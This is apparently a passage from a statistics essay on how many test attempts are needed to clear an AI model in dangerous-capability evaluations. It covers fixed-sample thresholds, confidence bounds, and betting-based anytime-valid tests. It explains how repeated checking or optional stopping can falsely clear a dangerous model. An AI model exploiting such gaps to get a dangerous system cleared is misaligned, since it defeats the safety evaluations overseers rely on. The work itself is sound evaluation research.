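$$t(n)=\max\Big\{x:\ \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_0^k(1-p_0)^{n-k}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

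The sum is the chance that a model at the danger level succeeds $x$ times or fewer in $n$ attempts. More capable models are less likely to score that low, so the limit also holds for them.

If the danger level is 10% and the error limit is 5%, a model at the danger level fails $n$ times in a row with probability $0.9^n$, which is 5.2% at 28 attempts and 4.7% at 29. So a model needs at least 29 attempts to be cleared. One success is acceptable once the probability of at most one success, $0.9^n+0.1n\times0.9^{n-1}$, is 5% or less. This probability is 5.2% at 45 attempts and 4.8% at 46. The table gives the smallest number of attempts at which each number of successes clears a model.

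| Successes allowed | Danger level 30% | Danger level 10% | Danger level 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 29 | 299 |
| Up to 1 | 14 | 46 | 473 |
| Up to 2 | 19 | 61 | 628 |
| Up to 3 | 24 | 76 | 773 |

A framework could publish the 10% column and let each laboratory choose its own number of attempts. One laboratory might plan 29 attempts and another 76, and each would have at most a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model. Laboratories can base the choice on their budget or the price of an attempt, but not on the results.

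The allowed success rate is well below the danger level when $n$ is small. With 76 attempts, the threshold is 3 successes, or 3.9%. With 1,000 attempts, it is 84, or 8.4%, and the allowed rate approaches 10% as attempts increase.

Because totals are whole numbers, the actual risk is often well under the limit. At 45 attempts, only a total of zero clears the model, and a model at the danger level has just a 0.9% chance of that. This extra strictness also makes safer models less likely to clear. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 64% chance of clearance at 45 attempts and a 92% chance at 46, so it makes sense to plan for one of the numbers in the table. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this kind of trade-off. Some regulators require exact methods because they never fall short of their stated confidence, but these methods can be stricter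 than necessary.

Medicine has a precedent for thresholds that depend on sample size. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a vein-widening treatment for multiple sclerosis, lists how many serious adverse events should alert the investigators at each stage. The number is 2 for 13 to 27 patients and 3 for 28 to 44, and it keeps rising with more patients. These thresholds are meant to flag possible harm, so staying below one doesn't show that the treatment is safe. They are also calculated differently, using a 90% posterior probability that the true rate is above 4%.

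### The same rule as a bound

Testers can reach the same decisions by calculating an upper bound on the model's success rate. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to turn a count of successes into a range of plausible rates. Only the top of the range matters for clearance. With $x$ successes in $n$ attempts, the upper bound $\bar p$ is the rate at which a total of $x$ or fewer would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

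$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=\alpha.$$

The left side falls as the rate rises, so $\bar p$ is at or below $p_0$ exactly when $x$ is at or below $t(n)$. For example, one success in 46 attempts gives a bound of 9.9%. Publishing the bound is more useful than publishing the verdict alone, because readers who would set a different danger level can compare the bound with theirs.

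With no successes, the equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^n=\alpha$, so $\bar p=1-\alpha^{1/n}$. For a 5% error limit this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. This approximation, called the rule of three, is slightly too cautious for small $n$. At 29 attempts it gives 10.3%, while the exact bound is 9.8%.

Google's cybersecurity tests ranged from 10 to 200 attempts per challenge, and the bound depends heavily on that number. If a model never succeeds at a challenge, ten attempts rule out only success rates above 26%, while 200 attempts rule out any above 1.5%.

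A framework would also have to specify whether its 95% confidence is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided interval splits the 5% error equally between its two ends, leaving 2.5% for the upper bound. With a danger level of 10%, a model would then need 36 clean attempts instead of 29.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. This is expected, because the rule gives an upper bound. Similarly, if a model fails all ten attempts, the test was too short to rule out a 26% success rate, but it doesn't suggest that the model succeeds that often.

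### What a clean result can hide

The number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the danger level. Kaur calculates that, to keep the chance of false clearance below 5%, testers need 299 prompts without a harmful output for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and nearly 300,000 for 0.001%. Sampling alone soon becomes impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of runs needed to certify a failure rate of one in a billion at three billion, all without a failure.

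Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites. Seven have enough prompts for a clean result to be good evidence at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough at 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Even on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, the chance is 12%. A laboratory that has seen no harmful output in 520 prompts can say that the rate is probably below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur points out that laboratories could report this without extra work, since they already have the numbers.

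All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, and correlated attempts make the real requirement larger.

A single success in a long test can also be evidence of safety. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. One harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. No harmful outputs would favour it by a factor of about 14. This is the reason to let $t(n)$ rise with the number of attempts instead of treating any success as disqualifying.

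### Comparing two models takes more attempts

Developers sometimes argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already released. This is a different statistical claim from a bound on one model's harm rate. According to Kaur, 299 prompts are enough to bound a single model's rate at 1%, but detecting the difference between a model with a 1% rate and one with a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a one-sided 5% error rate. With 250 prompts per model, the chance is only 15%.

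The gap between 299 and 3,679 is somewhat misleading because only the larger figure includes a requirement that the test usually succeed. A model with a true rate of 0.5% gets through 299 prompts without a harmful output only 22% of the time. Testers need about 2,000 prompts, and must allow some harmful outputs, to give that model an 80% chance of being cleared against a danger level of 1%. Comparing models still takes more prompts, since the laboratory has to test both, but not twelve times as many.

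A small comparison that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for experiments in which people try harmful tasks with and without a model's help. They recommend equivalence tests, which require positive evidence that the effect lies within a range that policymakers have set as acceptable. The threshold family $t(n)$ likewise treats the model as dangerous until the results make that hard to believe.

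### The error limit is not the chance that a cleared model is dangerous

The chance that a cleared model is dangerous depends on how many of the models being tested are dangerous and how capable the others are, so an error limit of 5% does not guarantee that this chance is at most 5%.

Suppose a laboratory tests only two kinds of model, a dangerous kind with a true success rate of 10% and a safe kind with a rate of 1%. It makes 29 attempts with each model and clears those with no successes. It will clear 4.7% of the dangerous models and 74.7% of the safe ones. If the two kinds are equally common among the models tested, 5.9% of the cleared models are dangerous. With the same error limit, that figure rises to 36% if nine in ten of the models tested are dangerous, and falls to 0.7% if only one in ten is.

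The share of cleared models that are dangerous also depends on the other models' success rate. If their true rate is 5% instead of 1%, they get through 29 attempts without a success only 23% of the time. With equal numbers of dangerous and other models, 17% of the cleared models are then dangerous.

Kaur shows how to include these prior odds in the decision, along with how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the laboratory should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start even, the test has to shift them by a factor of 100. In the example with rates of 10% and 1%, each clean attempt shifts them by a factor of 1.1, so 29 clean attempts shift them by a factor of about 16, and the laboratory needs 49.

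The test requires many more clean outputs when the two rates are closer together. In Kaur's example, the harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, and reaching the same factor of 100 takes 915 clean outputs in a row. But a model with a 0.5% rate would produce that many only about 1% of the time, so a laboratory would again need a longer test that tolerates some harmful outputs.

Someone has to choose the prior odds, though, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree about them. An error limit is a narrower claim that avoids this dispute. A framework can state one without knowing how common dangerous models are, as long as it doesn't describe the limit as the probability that a released model is dangerous.

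### Checking the results along the way

The thresholds work for any one number of attempts chosen in advance, but not if testers watch the running total and stop as soon as the model passes. The upper bound falls with each unsuccessful attempt and jumps with each success, so a tester who can choose when to stop can wait for a low point. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observed such jumps when they repeatedly sampled a language model's answers to one prompt and four were harmful.

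The effect is easy to calculate for a model exactly at a danger level of 10%. The number of successes never falls, so testers who check after every attempt can first clear a model only when the threshold rises, which happens at attempts 29, 46, 61, 76 and so on.

The chance of clearance at attempt 29 is $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. If the model survives that check uncleared, it can be cleared at attempt 46 only if it had exactly one success in the first 29 attempts and none in the next 17. This has probability

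$$29\times0.1\times0.9^{28}\times0.9^{17}=2.9\times0.9^{45}\approx2.5\%.$$

The total by attempt 46 is therefore 7.2%. It reaches 9.0% by attempt 61 and 10.3% by attempt 76, about twice the error limit.

The total error rate grows more slowly than it would with four separate tests, where it would reach about 18%. *Sequential Analysis*, a statistics textbook chapter, explains that the errors overlap because later checks include the data from earlier ones.

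The inflation is worst for models near the danger level. With the same procedure, a model with a true rate of 12% has a 4.7% chance of being cleared by attempt 76, and a model at 20% has a 0.2% chance. So repeated checking is unlikely to clear a model far above the danger level, but the framework's guarantee no longer holds for models just above it.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, based on calculations from 1969, gives the error for a test equivalent to checking after every toss whether a coin is fair. A nominal error of 5% becomes 10.7% by 20 tosses and 22.7% by 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) used simulation to extend the test to 150 tosses and found an error of 26%. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson warned doctors that ten unadjusted looks at a trial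 raise a 5% error to nearly 20%, but American and European regulators endorsed planned, adjusted looks only in 1998, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

AI testers have a reason to look at results early, since attempts are expensive. The British AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that stops an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough. Pilditch (2026) reports in *Knowing When to Stop* that it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine experiments, while changing the average score very little. It is more cautious about stopping when the measured success rate is below 1%, because rare successes matter most there. The tool stops based on precision, not on whether the result is favourable, but estimates near zero become precise sooner, so the results still influence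 when testing ends. Testers who applied $t(n)$ to whatever total they had at that point would lose the fixed-number guarantee.

The same problem can arise when testers extend a test. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying automated control policies, tabulates the minimum number of trials for each number of observed failures. With no failures, about 45 trials are enough to certify a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence. To save effort, it also suggests collecting more data only when certification still looks feasible. Stopping early when it doesn't is harmless, because that can't produce a false certification. But if testers certify a policy after 45 trials without a failure, and otherwise continue to 77 trials and accept one failure, the chance of wrongly certifying a policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% is 14.5%, not the intended 10%.

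Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones can hide real risks. That is good advice when a significant result indicates a risk. For $t(n)$, a significant result clears the model, so lenient corrections increase the chance of clearing a dangerous model.

### If testing never has to end

With an unlimited budget, testers who keep checking are certain to clear a model exactly at the danger level eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total strays from its expected value. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) uses it to show how narrow a bound can be if it has to hold at all times. For a model at the danger level, the theorem implies that, with probability 1,

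$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{np_0-S_n}{\sqrt{2np_0(1-p_0)\ln\ln n}}=1.$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which the number of successes falls below its expected value. For large $n$, the 5% threshold is about 1.645 standard deviations below that value, where one standard deviation is $\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}$. But the theorem implies that the shortfall will come close to $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard deviations infinitely often. Since $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows without limit, the shortfall eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard deviations, including 1.645.

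A smaller error limit doesn't help if testers apply it in the same way. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) shows that even when a test's error is only 0.1%, an unscrupulous experimenter who keeps sampling will eventually get the false result they want. Robbins adds that this can happen without any intent to deceive the statistician, because the experimenter is often also the statistician.

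However, the growth is so slow that $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ is still only 2.3 at a million attempts. No laboratory will run a test long enough for the theorem's certainty to matter. The more practical concern is that the error doubles within 76 attempts.

Robbins's simplest remedy was to fix the number of attempts in advance, though he thought this would often be too rigid. He also suggested agreeing on a minimum and a maximum and calculating the error over that range. Testers who want no maximum need stricter thresholds. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs bounds that hold at every number of attempts at once, and one set of such thresholds follows from them.

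## Can one set of thresholds hold whenever testing stops?

Testers can check the results after every attempt and stop whenever they like without exceeding a 5% error limit, if they use somewhat stricter thresholds than they would if they had fixed the number of attempts in advance. The proof treats the test as a series of bets.

### Betting that the model is safe

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review methods that measure the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money a bettor would have made betting against it at fair odds. Here the hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, meaning that each attempt succeeds with probability at least $p_0$. The bettor thinks the true rate is some lower value, $p_1$, and starts with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies the account by $p_1/p_0$, and each failure multiplies it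 by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$. After $n$ attempts with $S_n$ successes, the account holds

$$M_n=\frac{p_1^{S_n}\,(1-p_1)^{n-S_n}}{p_0^{S_n}\,(1-p_0)^{n-S_n}}.$$

This quantity, a likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the results are if the true success rate is $p_1$ than if it is $p_0$.

Suppose the danger level is 10% and the safe rate is 1%. Each failed attempt then adds 10% to the account, and each success divides it by 10. If the model fails 20 times in a row, the account grows from 1 to 6.7, and a success on the next attempt reduces it to 0.67. Testers clear the model if the account ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error limit.

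Let $q$ be the probability that the next attempt succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The expected multiplier is

$$q\,\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-q)\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

When $q$ equals $p_0$, this is $p_1+(1-p_1)$, which is 1. When $q$ is higher, it is less than 1, because the bettor loses money on successes. So the bettor can't expect to profit from any single bet against a dangerous model, and the account could reach 20 only by luck. We still need to know how often that could happen.

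The answer is at most 5% of the time. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20, or after $N$ attempts if that comes first. No bet has a positive expected gain, so the expected final balance is at most 1. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the account reaches 20. Those cases alone contribute at least $20\pi$ to the expected balance, and the other cases can't subtract anything because the account never goes negative. Therefore $20\pi\le1$, and $\pi$ is at most 5%. This is true for every $N$, so it's also true if testing never ends:

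$$P\big(M_n\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for at least one } n\big)\le\alpha.$$

This result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. Ramdas and colleagues recount that Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit is unlikely to win all the casino's money. Testers can clear a model only if the account reaches 20, and for a dangerous model the chance of that is at most 5%, no matter why they stop testing.

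The argument doesn't require the attempts to be independent. Testers can rewrite the prompt after a failure or choose the next task based on earlier results, and the model can learn during testing. The guarantee covers any model whose chance of success on each attempt, given everything that happened before it, is at least 10%.

An average success rate of 10% is not enough, though. Suppose testers pick one of two prompts at random and use it throughout, and the model never succeeds with the first but succeeds 20% of the time with the second. Its average rate is 10%, yet testers will clear it at least half the time. As failures accumulate, it becomes more likely that they picked the first prompt, so the chance of success on the next attempt, given those failures, falls well below 10%.

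### The thresholds

Solving $M_n\ge1/\alpha$ for the number of successes gives a threshold for every $n$:

$$t(n)=\left\lfloor\frac{n\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}-\ln\frac1\alpha}{\ln\frac{p_0(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_0)}}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and a negative result means that testers can't clear the model yet. In the example, the formula comes to $0.0397n-1.25$, rounded down. Testers can therefore clear a model with no successes from attempt 32, with one success from attempt 57, and with two from attempt 82. If they fix the number of attempts in advance, they need 29, 46 and 61 attempts respectively.

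If the model is cleared at attempt 32 and testing continues, later successes may push its total back above $t(n)$. A framework can let the clearance stand or withdraw it, and the error limit holds either way because it covers the chance of ever clearing a dangerous model. Testers can't restart with a new stake of 1 after a bad run, because each restart is a new test with its own 5% risk.

For a model exactly at the 10% danger level, the rule uses nearly all of the 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) explains exactly what makes up the gap between Ville's limit and the true error. One source is overshoot. The account grows in steps, so it usually ends up a little above 20 instead of landing on it. For this model, the account averages about 21 when it crosses, so the chance of false clearance is about 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

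The overshoot can be larger in other cases. De la Peña and colleagues work through an example that tests whether a coin is fair by betting that it lands heads 90% of the time. With a nominal limit of 5%, the actual error within 50 tosses is 3.5%.

### One bet is too narrow

The rule has a serious weakness, which is that it may never clear a model whose true success rate is well below the danger level. The allowed success rate never gets above 3.97% because the line $0.0397n-1.25$ has a fixed slope. If the true rate is below about 4%, the account grows in the long run and testers will eventually clear the model. If it is higher, the account tends towards zero, and only early luck can get the model cleared. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the danger level, has about a 53% chance of being cleared, even with unlimited attempts. At 7% the chance is about 18%.

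Choosing a different $p_1$ creates a different problem. Betting on 5% raises the slope to 7.2%, but a model with no successes then can't be cleared until attempt 56. Betting on 0% clears a model with no successes at attempt 29, the same as when the number of attempts is fixed in advance, but a single success takes all the bettor's money and the model can never be cleared. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it.

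The bettor can instead divide the stake among many rates. Each share is a separate account that can't expect to profit against a dangerous model, so neither can the total, and Ville's inequality applies as before. Spreading the stake evenly over every $p_1$ from 0 to $p_0$ gives

$$\bar M_n=\frac1{p_0}\int_0^{p_0}\frac{p_1^{S_n}\,(1-p_1)^{n-S_n}}{p_0^{S_n}\,(1-p_0)^{n-S_n}}\,dp_1.$$

If every attempt has failed, the integral is simple:

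$$\bar M_n=\frac{1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}}{p_0\,(n+1)\,(1-p_0)^n}.$$

If the danger level is 10%, this is 19.2 after 42 clean attempts and 20.9 after 43, so a clean record is enough from attempt 43 onward.

That is 11 attempts later than with the single bet on 1%. In return, testers will eventually clear any model whose true rate is below 10%, because part of the stake is always on rates close to the true one. That part grows exponentially until it outweighs the losses on the rest. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures.

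A laboratory can split the stake unevenly. If it expects most of its models to be near 1%, it can put half on 1% and spread the rest over the range. For each number of successes, the table gives the first attempt at which a model is cleared.

| Successes allowed | Number fixed in advance | Single bet on 1% | Stake spread over 0–10% | Half on 1%, half spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 | 43 | 36 |
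| Up to 1 | 46 | 57 | 66 | 60 |
| Up to 2 | 61 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
| Up to 3 | 76 | 107 | 103 | 106 |

The spread bet overtakes the single bet at three successes. At 1,000 attempts, it allows 72 successes, compared with 38 for the single bet, 70 for the half-and-half version, and 84 for a number fixed in advance.

Another option is to update $p_1$ after each attempt, using the success rate so far. Each bet is fair as long as the bettor places it before seeing the result. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw observed rate. After a run of failures that rate is zero, so the bettor would stake everything on the next attempt failing. A slightly smoothed estimate avoids this.

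### How close to the danger level can the thresholds get?

No set of thresholds that holds whenever testing stops can do as well at every $n$ as thresholds set for a number of attempts fixed in advance. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between $np_0$ and $t(n)$ must eventually grow about as fast as $\sqrt{2np_0(1-p_0)\ln\ln n}$, or a model exactly at the danger level is certain to be cleared at some point. The gap grows slightly faster with the spread bet, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n\ln n}$. With the single bet, it grows in proportion to $n$, so the allowed rate levels off below $p_0$.

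Howard and colleagues show how to reach the slower rate. They divide the attempts into periods, each several times as long as the one before, give each period a share of the error limit, and draw the best straight line for that period. Joining the lines produces what they call a stitched boundary. They give a formula for one version, which for attempts scored as success or failure becomes

$$np_0-t(n)\approx0.85\sqrt{n\left(\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln\frac{5.2}{\alpha}\right)}.$$

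This formula is disappointingly strict in the running example. It doesn't clear a record with no successes until attempt 379, and at 1,000 attempts it allows only 37 successes. This is partly because it assumes that results vary as much as fair coin tosses, instead of using the smaller variance at the danger level. A version that uses the actual variance at a 10% success rate clears a record with no successes at attempt 116, still nearly three times as many attempts as the spread bet needs.

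The slower growth rate helps only in very long tests. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* explains that every such boundary has the same total error to distribute, so one that is tighter later must be looser early on. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) likewise describes the faster-shrinking bounds as mostly of theoretical interest. Howard and colleagues prefer mixtures in practice and don't recommend their own stitched formula unless a simple closed form is vital. In one of their comparisons, a mixture was the tightest option over about three orders of magnitude, whereas few experiments run more than 100 times as long as their earliest possible stopping point.

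Testers can also report a running upper bound on the success rate instead of a verdict. For each possible rate, they keep a separate account for betting against it, and they rule out the rate if its account reaches 20. The remaining rates give a bound that holds at every attempt simultaneously, which statisticians call a confidence sequence. After 100 clean attempts with the stake spread as above, the bound is 4.4%. If the testers had committed to 100 attempts in advance, it would be 3.0%.

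### Planned looks and a maximum number of attempts

A laboratory that doesn't need to be able to stop at any time can do better by deciding in advance when it will check the results. If it checks only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 attempts, it can divide the 5% among those four checks. With thresholds of 0, 3, 7 and 11 successes, a model at the danger level has a 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.7% chance, respectively, of scoring at or below the threshold. These add up to 4.4%, but the chance of this happening at least once is lower because the same model can score at or below the threshold at more than one check.

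| Attempts | Successes allowed: number fixed in advance | Four planned looks | Any stopping, spread bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 150 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Taking four looks instead of one therefore raises the threshold at each look by only one success. Clinical trials use this approach, which statisticians call alpha-spending or error-spending. Trial designers usually decide how much of the allowed error probability to use up by each stage and then calculate the thresholds, keeping the early ones strict.

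A betting rule needs no such budget. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the required balance stays at $1/\alpha$ whenever and however often the investigators look. The rule still determines how the error is spread across attempts. With the single bet on 1%, most false clearances come early, because a model at the danger level has a 3.4% chance of being cleared at attempt 32, 0.9% at attempt 57 and 0.3% at attempt 82.

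Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that any trial design from a broad adaptive class can be rewritten as a betting test, and vice versa. They see the difference between the two mainly as one of emphasis. Adaptive trials are designed to use up the whole error limit, whereas betting tests leave some unused so that testing can continue later.

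If the laboratory can commit to a maximum number of attempts, a betting rule can recover some of that unused error. In another coin example from de la Peña and colleagues, the bettor suspects that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Within 150 tosses, the usual requirement of 20 produces a false result for a fair coin only 2.95% of the time. Lowering the requirement to 13.15 raises that rate to almost exactly 5%, and the chance of detecting the biased coin from 64% to 71%. But with the lower requirement, the error can exceed 5% if testers continue past 150 tosses.

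Other methods also take advantage of a deadline. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs bounds that stay close to a standard bound for a fixed number of attempts throughout a stated range. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) uses machine learning to find betting strategies suited to a deadline, while keeping the guarantee valid whenever testing stops. According to the paper, a learned strategy is harder to interpret than a hand-made one. This is a drawback for a safety framework, because outsiders should be able to check its thresholds.

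Any of these methods is much better than checking repeatedly without an adjustment. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated studies that each compared two groups with no real difference between them and checked the data 100 times. An unadjusted 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a betting test.

### Adding a boundary for danger

So far, the test can clear a model but can't establish that it's dangerous. The balance may be low only because the model succeeds more than 4% of the time, and its success rate could still be well below the danger level.

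Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, has a lower boundary. According to Brannath and Fischer, the single-bet rule is equivalent to Wald's test without that boundary. Testers can add one by applying the argument in reverse. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the chance that the account ever falls to 0.2 is at most 20%. If the laboratory accepts that risk of a false alarm for such a model, it can end the test at 0.2 and rule against the model. A single success within the first eight attempts would then end the test.

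But this boundary only compares 10% with 1%. A model with a true rate of 5% is below the danger level but has a 34% chance of succeeding within those eight attempts and so being declared dangerous. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents to check whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The test needs 52 or 34 attempts on average, depending on which is true, compared with about 109 for a fixed-number test. In that example success is desirable, and the method allows a 10% chance of approving an agent that has got worse but only a 5% chance of rejecting a good one. A safety framework would probably reverse those priorities.

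To confirm danger, testers need a second bettor who wagers that the success rate is above the danger level $p_0$. Each success multiplies this bettor's account by $p_2/p_0$ and each failure by $(1-p_2)/(1-p_0)$, where $p_2$ is a rate above $p_0$. If the model's chance of success never exceeds $p_0$, this bettor can't expect to profit either, and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The second bettor, too, can spread the stake, in this case over all rates from 10% to 100%.

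| Attempts | Clear the model | Unresolved | Confirm danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not possible | 0–4 successes | 5 or more |
| 20 | Not possible | 0–6 | 7 or more |
| 43 | 0 successes | 1–11 | 12 or more |
| 66 | 0–1 | 2–15 | 16 or more |
| 103 | 0–3 | 4–21 | 22 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–72 | 73–135 | 136 or more |

Each bettor can use the full 5% because a model is either at or above the danger level or below it, so only one of the two mistakes is possible for any given model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* proves the same point for its own pair of tests. The two limits can also differ. A developer willing to accept a 20% risk of a false alarm can confirm danger when the second account reaches 5, which takes four successes instead of five in ten attempts.

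The unresolved region narrows as a share of the attempts, from 1–11 successes out of 43 to 73–135 out of 1,000, but it never disappears. A model exactly at the danger level has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing each boundary, so at least nine times in ten it will stay unresolved however long testing continues. A framework has to specify what happens to unresolved models, and the error limit holds only if they aren't cleared. Google's verdict of "cannot rule out", which triggers safeguards, is one option.

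### Any-stopping tests of language models

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in earnest in 2026, mostly to measure accuracy or reliability and not dangerous capabilities.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's score from part of a fixed pool of questions. It predicts the results for the questions it hasn't evaluated, then corrects for errors in those predictions. Testers can stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. In the experiments, this took 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than the baseline methods did.

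The pool is itself a sample, so applying its results to questions in general adds uncertainty. *CELEUS* accounts for this with a margin that depends only on the size of the pool. With 1,000 questions and half of a 5% error limit set aside for this uncertainty, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, even if testers evaluate every question. If the danger level is 10%, the margin takes up nearly half of the range below it.

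*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to choose which questions to ask a new one. Asking questions at random sometimes worked better than the paper's more sophisticated strategies. One reason is that when a strategy makes some questions very unlikely to be asked, the bettor has to place smaller bets, so evidence builds up more slowly.

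Evidence can also build up very fast. *SLICE* (2026) describes an audit of whether a company is secretly answering some queries with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The auditor asks for a random digit, because language models are bad at randomness, each in its own way. In the tests, each model's most common answer was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence. Evidence builds up more slowly in dangerous-capability tests of a safe model, because nearly all the results are failures, and with a danger level of 10% a bettor can gain at most about 11% from each one.

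*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* is closer to a safety test, since it looks for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly. It uses two betting accounts, one for the bet that such a weakness exists and one for the bet that the auditor's search won't find one. If neither account reaches its threshold, the audit is inconclusive. Some audits reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. However, auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems that did have a weakness. Those results were statistically correct, because the systems had survived those particular searches, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the systems were robust.

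Other projects treat "inconclusive" as a formal result. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), which compares a new AI agent with an older one, has four verdicts: promote, reject, continue and abstain. "Continue" means that more results are needed, while "abstain" means that the budget ran out before the evidence was sufficient. A safety framework could use the same distinction, since an unresolved result after 30 attempts may call for more testing, and one after 3,000 probably calls for safeguards.

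Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples repeated answers to a question until it's clear whether the rate of made-up answers is acceptable. If it's too high, or the question remains undecided when the budget runs out, the system gives no answer. The method uses a stitched bound, which is supposed to hold at every sample size:

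$$R\le\hat R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the true rate of made-up answers, $\hat R_n$ is the observed rate after $n$ samples, and $\delta$ is the error limit. The bound is slightly too tight for that guarantee. Its $\ln\ln n$ term has the smallest coefficient that the law of the iterated logarithm allows when $R$ is exactly 50%. A sharper form of the law shows that such a bound is certain to fail eventually at that rate, though possibly only after an astronomically large sample. At a rate like 10%, the results vary less, so the bound is loose enough to avoid this problem.

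## How many attempts does the guarantee cost?

The number of attempts needed depends mostly on how far the model's true success rate is below the danger level. Testers can clear a model with a few dozen attempts if it almost never succeeds, but they may need thousands if its success rate is just below the danger level.

The betting argument gives an estimate. Suppose the bettor happens to know the model's true rate, $p$, and bets on it. On a logarithmic scale, each success adds $\ln(p/p_0)$ to the account, which is a negative number, and each failure adds $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$. The average gain per attempt is therefore

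$$D(p,p_0)=p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Statisticians call this the relative entropy between $p$ and $p_0$. It measures how quickly results from a model at $p$ become hard to explain if the rate is really $p_0$. Testers clear the model when the logarithm of the account reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the average number of attempts is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(p,p_0)}.$$

With a danger level $p_0$ of 10% and a true rate $p$ of 1%, each failure adds 0.095 and each success subtracts 2.303. Since 99% of attempts fail, the average gain $D$ is 0.071 per attempt. For a 5% error limit the target is 3.0, and reaching it takes about 42 attempts. The same calculation gives 179 attempts for a true rate of 5%, about 1,260 for 8% and about 5,200 for 9%. Near the danger level, $D$ is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between $p$ and $p_0$, so halving the gap roughly quadruples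 the number of attempts.

No other method can beat these averages. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that the average number of attempts is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ for any test that keeps the error limit whenever testing stops and is certain to clear a safe model eventually. It also shows that very close to the danger level, the average must grow slightly faster than $1/D$, by an extra factor of order $\ln\ln(1/D)$.

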